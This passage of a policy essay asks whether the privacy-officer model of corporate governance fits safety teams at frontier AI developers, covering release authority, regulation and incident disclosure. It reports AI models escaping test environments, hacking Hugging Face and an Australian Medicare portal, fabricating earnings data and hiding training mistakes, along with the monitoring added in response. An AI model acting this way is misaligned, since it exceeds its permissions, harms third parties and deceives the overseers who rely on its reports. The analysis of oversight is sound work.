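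Troester-Falk thinks other work should go to other departments. Security staff should test whether an attacker can manipulate a model with malicious instructions, and data scientists should test it for bias. The privacy office can require a bias test without knowing how to do one. In many organizations, though, the department that should take the work is overloaded or doesn't exist yet, so the privacy office keeps it.

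Many privacy staff are already under strain. ISACA (2026), a professional association for technology governance and security, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals. Sixty-five percent said their job was more stressful than five years earlier, and the most common source of stress was how fast technology was changing.

Some of the missing skills aren't technical. One company in Hirsch's study had hired philosophers to work with its privacy and data ethics staff. When the company debated whether to offer encrypted communications that governments couldn't read, the lawyers focused on the legal implications and the engineers on building something fast and effective. The philosophers helped them consider what such communications would mean for society.

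Privacy officers' lack of technical skills is a good reason to keep technical testing out of the privacy office. It is a weaker reason to put someone else in charge, because the privacy officers in Privacy on the Ground also relied on specialists elsewhere in the company. But the person in charge needs to know enough to recognize a bad answer. A vendor might sign a contract promising to delete personal data on request, even though it has no way to remove that data from a model it has already trained. A privacy officer who doesn't know how training works could easily accept that promise.

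## Can the model work for safety teams at frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI developers build the most capable AI models. Their safety teams test these models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and advise on whether to release them. Nobody seems to have applied Bamberger and Mulligan's framework to these teams or tested it there. Mulligan did review a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, but that report advises on policy and does not study how safety teams work.

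The comparison therefore has to rely on reported events and the companies' own documents, which describe their formal safety policies. Learning how safety works in practice would require interviews like Bamberger and Mulligan's, and preferably some like Waldman's too.

### Who decides on a release

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying out its policy on severe risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the July 2026 version, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive approve it and make the final decision about developing and releasing models. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

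The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already create. On paper the officer can block a release by refusing to approve it, but the policy has no rule for what happens if the chief executive disagrees.

OpenAI's safety advisers have less formal power. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each major model and makes a recommendation. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the chief executive or a delegate makes every final decision. The leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and OpenAI (2025) says the board's safety committee can delay a release. In August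 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework.

Google gives the least detail. The governance section of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a single paragraph that names no officer or committee, and an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it "thin". In a separate report, Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. There is also a council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

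Anthropic's officer looks most like a leading chief privacy officer, and may be more senior. In October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. A co-founder has easy access to the chief executive but also a stake in the company's commercial success, and Kaplan has another demanding job. OpenAI's advisers, by contrast, depend on the leadership for reappointment. Neither Kaplan nor the advisers have the legal protection of a German data protection officer.

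The boundary-spanning role, which took up about half of a leading US privacy officer's time, is harder to find. The duties Anthropic lists for its officer include reviewing major contracts, making sure safety work has enough resources and handling staff reports of violations, but none involves meeting regulators or critics. Other people at the company presumably do this, in which case the person who approves releases would hear the objections secondhand.

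OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four independent organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. These organizations could supply some of the outside judgment that a privacy officer used to collect, though they are there at OpenAI's invitation.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

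OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders of this research all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

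On either account, the specialists now work in several teams. That could be a form of distributed expertise, but it still needs a senior person who sees all the risks and can back up the specialists. The new arrangement might work as well as the old one if Jain has the time and authority to do this, which can't be determined from the reporting line alone.

The reorganization came a few weeks after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

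OpenAI then made a new monitoring system mandatory when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed. OpenAI also paused this training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. These are expensive changes to engineering work, and Waldman found less than this at most of the companies he studied. It's unclear whether the safety staff secured these changes or the executives were alarmed enough to make them anyway.

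In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Privacy offices rarely had this difficulty because they needed money and people, whereas safety researchers also need the same scarce chips as the teams building the next model.

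### Pressure from the law

The EU's new powers come closest to the pressure that the FTC put on US companies over privacy. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term vague enough that companies need experts to work out what it means for a particular model.

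Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). Until the Commission decides some cases, a safety officer has no precedents to show the board.

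OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a separate document for regulators that explains how the company meets the EU and California rules. The company's legal department manages updates to it. The Preparedness Framework still sets out OpenAI's own approach, which OpenAI says can go beyond the law. Leading privacy officers also wrote internal rules that went beyond the legal minimum. But two documents could also let the company satisfy regulators with one while making its real decisions under the other.

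California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law also forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger. This is narrower than the German protection because it doesn't cover staff who are punished for repeatedly saying no to product managers.

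An important weakness of SB 53, compared with a breach-notification law, is that its reports go to the state, which doesn't have to release them to the public and will publish only anonymized summaries. Customers and journalists won't see the reports themselves, so a company can't suffer much embarrassment from them.

The US government's approach to new models is harder to classify. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*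 (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

The US framework may come to resemble the French pattern, in which the regulator decided and the privacy officer passed on the answer. If officials decide when a model is safe enough, a company may care less about its safety officer's opinion and more about having someone who can get federal approval. This is an inference, since there is no research on how the framework affects safety staff.

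There are two reasons to doubt the comparison with French privacy officers. First, the French officers got detailed instructions, while the US administration has refused to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Someone who can work out what officials want might therefore become powerful, though that person could be a lawyer or a lobbyist rather than a member of the safety team. Second, officials need test results, and the safety team is well placed to produce them.

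AI companies also have a lot of influence over the rules that are supposed to constrain them. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed US and European policy experts in early 2024 about industry influence on US policy. In 15 of 17 interviews, experts said companies were shaping which issues policymakers took up. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy. But if a developer helps write the standard, its safety officer gains little by warning that outsiders will enforce it.

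### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency responsible, twelve weeks later, on September 10. The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The model did reach non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

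The breach became public later in September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected.

Breach-notification laws helped privacy officers by making failures public. The Medicare breach got at least as much publicity as most data breaches, and a safety officer at another developer could now cite it when asking for better monitoring. But the publicity didn't come from a legal duty like the one in US breach laws. Those laws cover exposed personal data, and the model apparently didn't access any. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report either, because the critical incidents it covers mainly involve death, injury or a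 greater risk of catastrophe.

On September 16, six days after it told Services Australia about the Medicare breach, OpenAI set its own deadlines for publishing incidents. It will publish them within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases involving third parties will take longer. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of these, so the new deadlines might not have helped Australia much.

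OpenAI published reports on six incidents that day, but the Medicare breach was not among them. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and later made up earnings data it couldn't find. In another, models in training tried to hide their mistakes. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Safety staff at other companies can learn from these cases, much as privacy officers learned from FTC settlements.

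But OpenAI chooses what to publish. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no shared disclosure standards. A developer that reports 19 cases can therefore look worse than one that has had 50 and reported none. Data breach laws reduce this disadvantage by requiring every company to disclose its breaches.

OpenAI's new procedure may still strengthen its safety staff. Any employee can flag a suspected incident and take the matter to senior leadership if they think the company is wrong to keep it quiet. Researchers could ask OpenAI's safety staff whether their authority and budgets have grown since the breaches, as happened for German data protection officers after scandals.

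### Where privacy is a poor guide

A privacy officer could warn executives that customers would leave. But severe AI harms may fall on people who have never used the product and so cannot stop buying it, such as hospital patients whose treatment stops after an attacker uses a model to shut down the hospital's computers.

Companies also faced pressure to protect privacy from groups other than their customers. German works councils defended employees, and the FTC could act for people who didn't know that a company had their data. Governments can do the same for the potential victims of AI, as Albanese did for Australians, but he was complaining about something that had already happened. To prevent a first disaster, a regulator would have to act on test results, which a company can dispute more easily than an actual event.

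Customer expectations also gave privacy officers a test they could apply to almost any product. That test applies to some AI failures, since nobody expects a research model to break into a government portal, but it doesn't help safety teams decide how much knowledge of viruses makes a model too dangerous to release.

Developers use capability thresholds instead. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and sorts models into tiers by what they could help someone do. These thresholds are more precise than customers' expectations, but a company can rewrite them, which it can't do with expectations. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), some of the changes added oversight, such as letting the trust request outside reviews. The July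 version revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research, which the company had found "difficult to operationalize".

Even a fixed threshold is hard to apply, because the methods for testing models are unsettled. Bommasani and colleagues noted the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument like those used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star".

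One reply, based on Bamberger and Mulligan's theory, is that uncertainty could make safety staff powerful, as it did privacy officers, because executives need an expert to interpret it. I find this only partly convincing because the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Privacy officers had to judge what people would accept and could learn by talking to them, whereas safety staff often don't know what the model can do. An executive who wants to release the model can pick the more reassuring reading of an ambiguous test, and the expert may also be wrong, as OpenAI was about the model that attacked Hugging Face.

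Competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. Privacy officers shared their methods freely because their companies didn't see privacy as a way to beat each other. A developer that uses 20 percent more computing power for monitoring has less for training, and one that delays a release may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Developers' policies reflect this pressure. OpenAI's policy lets it relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without one, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act collectively and for governments to change the incentives.

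But competition makes developers more reluctant to delay releases than to share safety practices. Developers publish their frameworks and borrow from each other, and OpenAI credits METR with first proposing the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better and costs no more to adopt. A safety officer could cite that promise to executives, much as privacy officers cited Microsoft's example. The promise would help less with an expensive safeguard, and Anthropic doesn't promise to hold back a release while it catches up.
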